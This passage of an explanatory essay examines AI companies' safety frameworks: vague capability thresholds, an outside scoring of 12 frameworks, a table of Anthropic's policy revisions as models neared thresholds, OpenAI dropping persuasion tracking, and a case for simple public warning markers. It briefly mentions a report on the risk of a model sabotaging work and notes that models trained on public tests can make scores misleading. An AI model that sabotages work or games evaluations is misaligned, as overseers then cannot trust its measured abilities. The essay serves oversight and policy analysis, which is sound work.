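Companies make similar decisions about far more serious harms in their safety frameworks, often in vague terms. Karnofsky quotes three of these frameworks as they stood in 2024. Google's lowest biological threshold was a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known threats. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's policy referred to a substantial increase in risk compared with search engines and textbooks. None of the companies explained how it had chosen its wording, though Karnofsky thinks they could have waited years for thorough research.

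Wording such as "significant" or "meaningful" matters most when the evidence is mixed. Two honest readers of the biology laboratory trial could disagree about whether its best estimate, a 1.4-fold gain for beginners, fits either word.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that matched its best rival on each criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The scores cover companies' written promises, which may differ from what they do, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

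OpenAI scored well for describing how it draws out a model's best performance and for having a safety advisory group, but its leaders can make decisions without that group. The framework also didn't commit the company to alerting outsiders if a model reached the Critical level, although the company did announce it for Astra.

### Thresholds that changed as models came near

Anthropic has revised its policy several times, often when a rule was about to matter or had just caused difficulty. The dates and changes here come mostly from Anthropic's own record.

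| Date | Change | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three | The latest evaluations had finished three days late |
| May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Anthropic began applying its stricter safeguards that month |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold |
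| April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled AI progress | Staff had recently reported fourfold gains in their own output |
| May 2026 | New wording on novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 the following month |

The largest change was the rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In an earlier version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy included a commitment to pause. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it lists its ability thresholds among its recommendations to the industry.

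Two weeks earlier, the threshold in question was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as crossing the threshold would have required.

The April change concerned what it means for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve overall, but that readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. If productivity had been the test, the March staff poll would have suggested that Mythos Preview had already passed. The poll was weak evidence, and AI progress is arguably the better measure. Still, whether a company had reached its threshold could depend on which reading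 was used.

In none of these cases did a company clearly move a threshold after a model passed it. The timing looks suspicious, but an honest company might revise its rules at the same moments, because people tend to find the faults in a definition when they first have to apply it. The direction of the changes is better evidence, and it is mixed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It also says it applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a line.

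Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the evidence was ambiguous, there was political opposition to regulation, and no company could achieve the safeguards at the higher levels alone. It could have kept the old structure and defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

OpenAI's framework originally tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. No OpenAI model had reached the High level for persuasion by then. A year later, leading models were beating elite debaters. OpenAI still restricted political uses of its models, but the framework no longer required it to check whether their persuasive ability had crossed a risk threshold.

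Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies publish a record of their changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a record, so its revisions are easier to criticise than most companies'.

### The case for simple markers

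A careful assessment of threat capacity requires time, expertise and often secret evidence, so a company that dislikes the result has many grounds for disputing it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But it was unsure whether its models had reached the thresholds, which made its public argument weak.

Simple markers avoid some of this trouble. Anyone can understand "a model finished the 32-step attack" or "AI agents broke into a real company". An outside tester can often check the claim with little effort, and a developer can't easily reinterpret it later. A marker that everyone sees at the same time can also start a discussion that a 200-page risk report would not.

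A simple marker can be useful without proving that danger is near, as long as people use it only to trigger a closer look. Suppose the closer look costs $1 million and could prevent $10 billion of damage, the lower of Karnofsky's two figures. It would be worth the money if more than one alarm in 10,000 were real and led people to prevent the damage. By that standard, many markers that AI has passed harmlessly would still have been worth having.

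The calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on public attention. If each one brings headlines about catastrophe, the public will soon stop listening, whereas a routine order for more tests can be wrong many times without much harm. Developers can also train models on a well-known public test, deliberately or not, until the scores reveal little about the models' other abilities. Testers can reduce that problem by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly, though this makes the marker a little less public.

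Simple markers are much less useful for ruling out danger. A model that hasn't finished the 32-step attack may be failing at only one step, or may find a different way in. A sensible rule would therefore be to start an expensive investigation by a fixed date if a marker appears, but never to cancel one because a marker is absent.
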